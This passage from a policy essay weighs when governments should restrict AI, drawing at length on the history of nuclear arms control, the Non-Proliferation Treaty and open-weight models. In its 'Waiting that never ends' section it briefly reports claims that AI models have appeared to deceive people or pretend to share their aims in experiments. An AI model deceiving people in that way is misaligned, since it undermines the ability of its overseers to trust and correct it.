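This history is strong evidence against relying on voluntary triggers once they become expensive. It is weaker evidence against legal triggers, because a law can make a company's domestic rivals stop at the same point. But a regulator would have the same trouble telling whether a model had become dangerous. One solution is to require protections whenever a developer can't show that the risk is low, which is roughly what Anthropic did in May 2025, but this will cause some false alarms. Suppose that, in the earlier example, such a rule imposed the cheaper limit in half of the cases where AI was harmless. With a 20% chance of being too late, waiting would then cost 70.6, slightly more than acting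 at once. A sufficiently cautious trigger therefore removes most of the practical difference between the middle view and the case for limits now.

### Waiting that never ends

Officials may also ignore evidence when it arrives. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that defenders of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for better evidence to delay regulation. Without rejecting the need for evidence, they want the first AI rules to help people find and study the risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules. This supports the middle view's case for preparing now, but companies might use the requirement for evidence before restrictions as a way to delay them.

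The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that if people had set triggers for a pause in 2020, they would have included AI appearing to deceive people or pretending to share their aims. It argues that AI has now done these things or come close. Nobody paused, though people may have had good reasons to change their minds, since a model that deceives someone in an experiment might do little harm in practice. But if people can always revise the trigger when AI reaches it, they may never act. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have met many people's earlier standards for a serious warning, yet by December the federal government still had no binding limit.

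Failing to act on evidence has the same effect as receiving it too late. If a government has a 20% chance of being too late and also ignores a quarter of the real warnings that come in time, its overall chance of failing is 40%. The expected loss from waiting rises to 71.2, so acting now is again the better choice. To avoid this, a legislature could write the trigger into law, name the official who must respond, and set a date after which restrictions apply unless it votes to postpone them. Winter and Bullock's plan includes conditional rules, but it mostly leaves elected officials to decide when to use the government's new capacity.

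Their fourth assumption creates a further difficulty. If capable institutions take years to build, and AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, governments that start now won't be ready in time. Preparation might still help with later dangers, but anyone who accepts that forecast has a reason to want a temporary limit while governments prepare.

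### Powers made for emergencies

Patel and others who fear government abuse worry about the opposite, that officials with new powers will be too eager to use them and will see problems that don't exist. Winter and Bullock take this danger seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers out of their plan, and they cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example of abuse. They also suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

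This restraint makes the plan safer for citizens but less useful in a crisis. A government with excellent testers but no legal power to stop a model might have to ask a slow-moving Congress for that power after the danger had become clear. Officials tend to improvise in the meantime. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it, and the public got it on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Later that month the White House was close to settling a framework for voluntary reviews, but it was still unclear which models it would cover and whether companies could really refuse (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). Officials can use informal pressure to catch a dangerous model, but they can also use it to punish a company they dislike, and the company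 may have no decision to challenge in court. A narrow legal power could be less open to abuse than having no formal power.

Winter and Bullock rely mainly on Congress and the White House to keep regulators in check. White House oversight is no protection when the White House is abusing the regulators' power. As a commenter on Bullock's article noted, the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that the president can fire at will members of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles much of the country's technology regulation. A new AI agency might be no more independent. Courts could be a better check if the law specified what officials had to prove and each order expired after a few weeks unless a judge renewed it.

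Recent proposals don't yet do this well. In November 2026 California and members of Congress proposed plans to allow emergency shutdowns of AI systems. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that these plans assume someone will recognise an imminent catastrophe, but don't define what evidence would justify a shutdown or ensure that anyone has tested the procedure. If the trigger is vague, officials could keep delaying a shutdown out of hesitation or use the trigger as a pretext to abuse their power.

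## How nuclear controls arose and what they achieved

The governments of the 1940s had not decided in advance what would lead them to control the atomic bomb. They considered secrecy, international ownership and disarmament, failed to agree, and adopted more modest controls later, usually after something had frightened them. Governments able to build the bomb were never inactive in the everyday sense, because they paid for the work, owned the results and decided who could know about them. But the nuclear powers also built and tested weapons for years without agreed limits, which is what critics of AI policy mean by inaction.

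### Secrecy before the bomb

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd, then living in London, realised that if each atomic reaction released neutrons that set off more than one further reaction, the reactions would multiply and might release enormous energy. He patented this chain reaction and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, had the same idea over the next five years.

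In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. Within about a week of the news coming out in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had all thought of the chain reaction. Szilárd meant to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. He eventually got Fermi to hold back some results, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in *Nature* in March and April. The second article showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April the *New York Times* discussed the possibility of huge fission explosions. The same day German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a military project followed immediately.

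Szilárd's efforts to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons were at best a limited or ambiguous success, according to Hatz's account of Katja Grace's findings. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that the institute had Grace check the story that he foresaw a dangerous technology and made it less risky. American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, including Fermi's measurements of graphite, which can slow neutrons in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, concluded that it wouldn't work and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Secrecy may have contributed to that mistake, but other German scientists had noticed the impurities, and the army may simply have thought pure graphite too expensive. Szilárd could keep the chain reaction secret while hardly anyone else had thought of it. After Hahn's discovery, he failed because he needed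 every good laboratory to cooperate and one refused.

He also helped to start the American bomb programme. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, warning that Germany might build a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, which achieved very little. When British scientists sent over a report showing that a bomb was feasible, the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working for the British, had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied. By Ord's figures the Americans spent about $15 million in the programme's first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. The United States came closest to doing nothing about the bomb in those early years, but that was because the programme was badly run, not because anyone had chosen restraint.

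### Carrying on without a German rival

German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb during the war. The Allies didn't know this, and fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project for two more years. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory that winter because he no longer had a reason to be there, but almost everyone else stayed. The project continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Its scientists tested a bomb in July, and in August the United States dropped one on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki.

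This history is good evidence that a race can continue after the rival who started it is gone. The project's original justification disappeared, and its leaders didn't seriously consider whether to stop. Momentum wasn't the only reason, since the United States was still fighting Japan and its leaders hoped to end that war quickly. They had also spent nearly $2 billion that they would have to justify to Congress, and some were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

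A few scientists had tried to make political leaders think further ahead. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on international control, warning that the alternative was an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that his memorandum to Roosevelt didn't explain how control would operate or how anyone would check it. That September, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the secret and make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so the secrecy did more to prevent negotiation than to keep Stalin from learning about the bomb.

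In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilárd, signed the Franck Report, named after their chairman, James Franck. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any later agreement would need. They proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

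Szilárd organised a petition in July. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, it spread quickly at Oak Ridge until the military stopped it as a security risk. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, thought the petition was a good idea but expected the military to use the bomb anyway.

The scientists changed none of these decisions, but some of them made better forecasts than government intelligence analysts later did. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years and a month after the first American test. Only months before the Soviet test, an American intelligence report had given mid-1953 as the most likely date, according to *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an Asterisk article by Carl Robichaud, who helps run a philanthropic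 programme on nuclear weapons.

The United States and Britain also tried to control the supply of uranium. By the end of the war they held about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but Ord notes that low-grade ore is too common for such a monopoly to last. The uranium that Soviet forces found in defeated Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year.

### An international owner for dangerous plants

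In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee on international control under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Its expert consultants, led by Oppenheimer, doubted that inspection alone would work. Reactors and enrichment plants can serve both power stations and bombs, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions as well as count its equipment. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which the committee finished in March, proposed to avoid this problem through ownership:

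1. A United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and every plant that made material for bombs.
2. No country could carry out these dangerous activities itself. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would have found a violation, whatever its owners said it was for.
3. Countries could still run power stations and do peaceful research under licence, with "denatured" fuel from the authority. The consultants thought nobody could use this fuel in a bomb, which was a technical mistake.
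4. The authority would do its own research, even on weapons, so that its scientists would recognise new dangers.
5. It would spread its plants among several countries. If the system collapsed and one country seized the plants on its soil, its rivals could do the same.
6. The United States would hand over its bombs, materials and plants in stages, but only once the authority existed.

According to an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and shared security than on immediate punishment. No one could have prevented a determined country from seizing a plant, but other countries would have known at once and would have had plants of their own. Plan A's proposal to put each side's data centres within the other's reach has a similar purpose.

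Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, presented the plan after changing it. On 14 June 1946 he told a United Nations commission that its choice was "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted no country to be able to veto it. He also left most mining and refining to private companies. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped the process early and lost very little.

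Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. Only the United States had atomic bombs to destroy. Under either plan, one side had to give up its main advantage before it knew whether the other would comply.

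On 1 July, while the talks continued, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. That December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Negotiations continued until 1949, and the commission lasted until 1952, according to the LessWrong post *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", with more causes than it needed. Distrust had been growing since early 1945, and the two countries had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 American officials had lost hope in the plan and, like the Soviets, were negotiating for propaganda. The argument over the veto probably mattered less than it seemed, since the only real penalty for a great power would have been war. Gromyko wrote decades later that Stalin would never have given up his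 own bomb and knew that Truman wouldn't give up his.

This is persuasive, but it is hard to prove that a single event was bound to happen. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they are studying one case, which a single shock might have changed, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, printed after the first strategic arms agreements in 1972, treats the arms race as a result of the plan's failure. The order of events is right, but the Soviet programme had been growing since 1943 and neither country paused its work during the talks, so the failure removed a chance to stop a race that was already under way.

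### Years without limits

The American and Soviet arsenals together grew from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The world total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986.

At least once in the early years, an American president turned down a specific limit that looked possible to check. After the Soviet test in 1949, Harry Truman had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A committee of scientific advisers under Oppenheimer unanimously opposed a crash programme. Two members, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested first inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build one. They thought it would need no inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead without making the offer. The United States tested a hydrogen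 bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one three years later.

Truman's decision fits McConnell and 't Hart's test for inaction, since he had a plausible alternative. That alternative might not have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But asking would have done the United States little harm, particularly if its scientists had continued their research while they waited for an answer.

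### Frightening events and the controls that followed

Most of the main nuclear controls followed an event that made a particular danger hard to ignore.

| Event | Control that followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fallout from the Castle Bravo test, 1954 | Ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, 1963 | 9 years |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the same test ban, 1963 | Under a year |
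| China's first test, 1964 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 4 years |
| India's first test, 1974 | Common rules for nuclear exporters, from 1974 | Months to 4 years |
| Discovery of Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | Stronger inspection rules, 1997 | 6 years |

Castle Bravo was an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in 1954. The bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers expected. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone, and one of the boat's 23 crew died that September. Within weeks of the test, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for all countries to stop testing. Formal negotiations began only in 1958, and then stalled. In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, and afterward both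 leaders wanted an agreement. They got past a long dispute over the number of inspections by leaving underground tests out of the ban.

The test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China went on testing in the atmosphere for years. It did much less to slow the arms race, because American and Soviet engineers tested underground instead. About three quarters of all nuclear tests have been underground.

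China's test in October 1964 made it more likely that India, Japan and others would want the bomb, and serious talks on a non-proliferation treaty began in Geneva the next year. Ireland had been proposing such an agreement since 1958, and the UN General Assembly had unanimously backed the idea in 1961. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by listing the equipment they would sell only under safeguards and by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules.

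Iraq had joined the treaty and admitted inspectors, but it also ran a secret weapons programme. Under a basic safeguards agreement, a country declares which sites and materials the IAEA may inspect. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. About 140 countries have accepted it, and the others don't have to follow it. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* that the system came to consist of the tools governments would accept, which were often not the most foolproof.

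A table like this makes crises seem more likely to produce new limits than they were, because it omits the ones that produced none. The Soviet test of 1949 led to the hydrogen bomb. When India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them within a few years. Governments also agreed to a limit without a disaster to prompt them when they banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica in 1959, where no such disaster had occurred.

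The Cuban missile crisis gives some support to the view that governments should prepare now and restrict AI later. The test ban came less than a year after the crisis, partly because diplomats and scientists had already spent five years working out what it might contain. Asterisk draws the lesson for AI that weak early rules can become stronger as warnings accumulate. With nuclear weapons this took about three decades, and the warnings were themselves dangerous.

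### The treaty bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires much less of its five nuclear powers than of everyone else, yet more than 180 other countries joined it. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), published by the Berlin research institute SWP, explains that most countries can safely give up the bomb if their neighbours do the same. Two rivals are both safer and richer if neither builds one than if both do. The treaty and its inspections give each some assurance that the other isn't building one.

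Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five nuclear powers promised not to hand over their weapons or help anyone else build them. In return, they kept the number of nuclear-armed countries small, reduced the ways a crisis could escalate and gained influence over the allies they protected. Negotiators later added promises to share peaceful nuclear technology and hold disarmament talks, which made the treaty more attractive to other countries, but they set no deadline for disarmament. France and China didn't join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have.

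In 1946 the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan for international control of nuclear weapons as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the two superpowers reached no agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argued in 2025 that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other. As Hatz summarises their argument, neither could by then hope to win a nuclear war, so both gained from keeping the number of nuclear states small. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable AI competition would be.

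The contrast between 1946 and 1968 fits their argument, but much else had changed in those 22 years. Stalin had died, Moscow had fallen out with China, and spy satellites let each superpower see more of what the other was doing. Soviet leaders were also especially keen to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. The talks moved forward in 1966 after Washington dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germany would have had a share.

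Two countries can also be vulnerable to each other without having equal arsenals. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban in 1963, the United States had seven or eight times as many warheads, yet a Soviet attack could still have killed millions of Americans. A country that is behind may therefore agree to some limits before it catches up. This makes the test ban a little more encouraging for Ferguson's hope of a deal with China than the caps on arsenals, which Moscow accepted only in 1972.

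### How much the controls changed

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. People often cite the difference as a measure of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved.

Kennedy's number is a poor baseline. Asterisk describes the secret study behind it, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973 (China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel), and that many others could follow if it became two to five times cheaper. Four of the eight eventually built nuclear weapons, though only China and Israel had done so by 1973. The study was too pessimistic, but much less so than Kennedy's upper figure.

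Later forecasts were also too gloomy. After India's test in 1974, the Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries with the ability and motive to build a bomb. Since then only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so, and South Africa dismantled its six weapons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. Potter complains in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* that people who predict a cascade of new nuclear states seldom draw on research into why countries have given up the bomb.

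*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, sets out the case made by the treaty's supporters that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. This is a good record, although North Korea secretly extracted plutonium while still a member. But the record doesn't show what members would have done without the treaty. Suppose 90 of 100 countries have no interest in the bomb and join, while the ten that want it stay out. Every weapons programme would then be outside the treaty, even if the treaty had changed nobody's mind.

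In 2016 Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the treaty's effect from this self-selection. They estimated how likely each country was to join in each year, and compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. For countries that faced serious threats and had the means to try, they estimated the chance of starting to pursue nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. If those chances stayed the same for ten years, about half of such countries outside the treaty would start a programme, compared with about 11% of those inside it.

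CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can settle the question. A country that secretly wants the bomb has good reason to look like one that doesn't, so the researchers may have matched countries with quite different intentions, though the difference would have to be large to reverse the result. There are also few programmes to study, and historians disagree about when some of them began and ended. Of 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant link. The treaty probably restrained some countries, but the evidence can't support a figure as precise as a sixfold reduction.

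Cost does not explain the slow spread of nuclear weapons well. The bomb was expensive, but West Germany and Japan could have afforded it, while Pakistan and North Korea built it with far less money. Enriching uranium also became easier after the war, when small teams developed working gas centrifuges, which Ord reports were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. If cost had been the main barrier, more countries should have built the bomb as the price fell.

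Alliances explain more. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and others, which reduced their need for a bomb, and the Soviet Union stopped its allies from trying to build one. In the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea to abandon a weapons programme, and South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. Alliances explain less well why neutral Sweden gave up a serious programme. Threats also mattered. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the possibility of sanctions probably deterred some governments. Asterisk gives perhaps the most weight to the norm among most governments that respectable countries don't build the bomb.

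These causes worked together, so nobody can say how much of the result is due to the treaty alone. Inspections gave allies and the UN Security Council evidence to act on, and security guarantees made it easier for states to sign. An AI treaty that copied only the inspections would leave out other things that helped.

Controls did much less to limit the arsenals of countries that already had nuclear weapons. The agreements of 1972 capped missile launchers but not warheads, so engineers put several warheads on each missile, and the world total kept rising until 1986. It has since fallen to about 12,000. Treaties made these cuts easier to check and harder to reverse, but the largest reductions came as the Cold War ended, when both sides had less reason to keep so many weapons. Some of the cuts in 1991 were made through parallel promises, without a treaty. The decline may now be over. Glaser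 (2025) wrote in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* that the number of nuclear weapons was rising again for the first time since the Cold War, which is true of counts that exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

### Accidents, luck and survival

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but several incidents came close to disaster. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One completed most of the steps needed to explode, and a government engineer later concluded that a single simple switch had prevented the explosion. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September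 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

By 1983 the superpowers had a hotline, a test ban and limits on their nuclear launchers. None of these helped Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who had minutes to decide whether a warning of an American missile attack was real. Engineers who made weapons and warning systems safer probably did more than treaties to prevent accidental nuclear war.

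The 81 years without nuclear war are only weak evidence that the system worked. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had about a 44% chance of avoiding it for that long. With a 0.1% chance each year, it would have had about a 92% chance. Someone who began by thinking these two levels of risk equally likely should now think the lower one about twice as likely as the higher, which is only slightly reassuring. The evidence may be weaker still, because a war that killed most people would have left few people to examine the record.

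The absence of nuclear war is also weak evidence about the effect of controls in particular. The superpowers avoided nuclear war between 1949 and 1963, when they had hardly any agreed limits, but that doesn't show that limits were useless. If Hendrycks meant in 2023 that cooperation reduced fallout and helped to keep the bomb from spreading, the evidence supports him. His broader claim that cooperation reduced the risk of nuclear war is plausible, but the absence of a war doesn't establish it.

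### The system in 2026

The expiry of New START in February 2026 left American and Russian strategic weapons without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal had obstructed efforts to extend the treaty. Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt a system built for two superpowers to three. Two rivals can accept equal caps, but with three, an American arsenal large enough to match Russia's and China's combined would look threatening to both. Other restraints are weakening too. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing, and in March 2026 France said it would enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

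The treaty's review conference, held in New York in April and May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed text. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, had circulated a very short draft after ten days to avoid the usual quarrels, but delegations kept adding demands. At the end, the United States insisted on a passage about Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran refused to let the text single it out. Israel and the United States had attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards, where, according to SWP, the agency had found no sign of material going to weapons. The two countries defended the attacks as a way of stopping proliferation. Critics feared that other governments would conclude that accepting inspectors offers little protection.

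Ukraine's experience may have taught a similar lesson. It disarmed in the 1990s partly in exchange for a Russian promise to respect its borders, and Russia later broke that promise.

SWP nevertheless considers the treaty resilient. Failed conferences are embarrassing, but almost every government still wants few nuclear states, and delegates defended the treaty in their closing speeches. SWP worries more about Russia and China using their arsenals to shield wars of conquest, and about American allies losing faith in American protection. *Durable Institution Under Fire*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, similarly finds that the system did best when one or two powers dominated the world and supported it. If alliances did as much as the treaty to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, doubts about them are a more serious threat than a conference's failure to agree on a final statement. Several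 European countries have joined a French initiative for closer nuclear cooperation, and some American allies are debating whether they need nuclear weapons of their own, though none was known to have decided to build them as of August 2026.

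## Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Governments were able to control nuclear weapons partly because the materials were scarce, states owned the weapons, and the danger was obvious. None of these conditions holds in the same form for AI, which makes it harder to control. These differences may also make AI more dangerous to leave alone, which critics of the nuclear comparison often don't mention.

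### A technology with many uses

AI is useful in almost every kind of work, whereas nuclear technology has mattered most in world politics as a weapon. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American scholars of defence technology, make this objection to the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, while companies put AI into products of every sort. Horowitz and Kahn expect even armies to use AI mostly for things other than weapons, such as supporting decisions. They take seriously the possibility that a model might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but they answer that having more physics PhDs also helps countries build such weapons, and nobody regulates degrees as if they were arms. This answer is weak because training a physicist takes years,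 while a model could give the same advice as a physicist to millions of people on the day of its release.

Historians question whether nuclear technology has a natural line between peaceful and military use. Röhrlich points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where peaceful use ended, and that governments settled that line through long political and technical bargaining. India, for example, called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or, if they keep running, for a bomb, and the usual boundary between low and high enrichment (20% uranium-235) is a convention. Governments could therefore agree on a line between acceptable and dangerous AI even though no natural one exists.

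Negotiators trying to limit AI would have a harder job than the nuclear negotiators, who could measure uranium. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, notes that the IAEA can use physics to estimate how much material a country needs for a bomb. The agency's figure for plutonium is eight kilograms. Nobody can give a similar figure for compute, because better data and training methods may produce a dangerous model from fewer chips.

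Horowitz and Kahn add that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. A country shut out of the best models can still do a great deal with slightly worse ones. They acknowledge that superintelligence might break this pattern by giving its first owner a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. This is a large exception because many advocates of binding limits worry about superintelligence in particular.

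Any broad limit on AI would indeed sacrifice more benefits because AI has so many uses, as Patel's comparison with industrialisation also implies. A country loses little by giving up enrichment if it can buy reactor fuel abroad, whereas a cap on AI could delay medicines. This is a good reason not to make AI scarce in general, but it doesn't count against every binding limit. The Food and Drug Administration, one of the bodies that Horowitz and Kahn prefer as a model, can keep a drug off the market, and Mallaby wants an AI regulator with the same power. Waiting also has a drawback, as Collingridge's dilemma implies, because a government will find it harder to withdraw a kind of model once hospitals and banks depend on it.

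### Copies and public release

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has the model, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article's claim that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such an adaptable capability.

Models that anyone can download are now close behind the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months. The gap with the most advanced AI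 is larger, because leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Still, these gaps are short compared with the four years in which only the United States had the bomb. If Epoch's figure holds, by about May 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as October's best.

Once someone runs a good model on their own machines, no company can notice that they are planning a chemical attack or make the model refuse to help. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* makes this point about DeepSeek and other cheap models.

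Defenders of the comparison can answer that a model still needs chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced ones and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. A criminal with the weights but few chips can run only a few copies of the model. Horowitz and Kahn think this bottleneck is temporary, since smugglers already get Nvidia's chips into China and Chinese firms have strong incentives to make their own. They think export controls give governments extra time, and that governments then have to decide how to use it. Hatz reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues, although they favour controlling compute, found no direct nuclear parallel to the release of weights, which could undermine controls on hardware.

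Copying therefore weakens almost any control that starts after release and makes the decision to release matter more, because no later government can reverse it. It also limits what one country can do. By Raschka's figures, an American ban on publishing weights would barely change the three-month gap, because the best downloadable model is Chinese. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. That advice is sensible for closed American models, which American law can reach, but a government that finished its domestic rules before discussing published weights with Beijing might find dangerous weights already in circulation.

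### No Hiroshima for AI

After August 1945, every government knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and governments don't agree on how dangerous it is. Panda thinks AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment", because the technology improves in steps and offices and armies adopt it gradually.

Even the arrival of superintelligence might be hard to notice. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, American aircraft caught the radioactive debris on paper filters, and some senior officials still refused to believe it. Panda adds that President Truman seems to have kept doubting it for years. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, Iskander Rehman of RAND writes that nobody is likely to have an equivalent of those filters for AI. He expects people to recognise superintelligence slowly, especially if it doesn't resemble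 human intelligence.

AI's lack of a shock like Hiroshima may matter less for diplomacy than it seems. According to Röhrlich, the story that Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb is too simple. Several people involved in early nuclear policy thought they couldn't prevent it, and governments took more than a decade to create the first international nuclear authority. Hiroshima led governments to consider Baruch's plan, but they didn't adopt it. The shock did produce agreement about the facts. Gromyko and Baruch disagreed about nearly everything else in 1946, but both accepted that atomic bombs worked.

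Skeptics of AI risk can fairly treat the absence of a disaster so far as some evidence against claims about present models, such as the claim that they already make mass murder easy. But it is very weak evidence against warnings about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

A government that waits for an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima before acting is also assuming that the harm will be sudden, visible and survivable. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a Stanford University research centre, criticises comparisons between AI and a sudden nuclear attack, partly because they encourage all-or-nothing thinking. It instead compares AI with nuclear winter, the years of cold and failed harvests that might follow a nuclear war. If AI does its damage that slowly, there may never be a single event that forces governments to act, which makes agreement on limits less likely and waiting for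 a shock more dangerous.

### Twenty-three years

Governments took 23 years to go from the first atomic bomb to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The same interval after ChatGPT's release in 2022 ends in 2045. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65% chance that superintelligence will arrive before 2028. Sentinel, a forecasting group, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW (2026).

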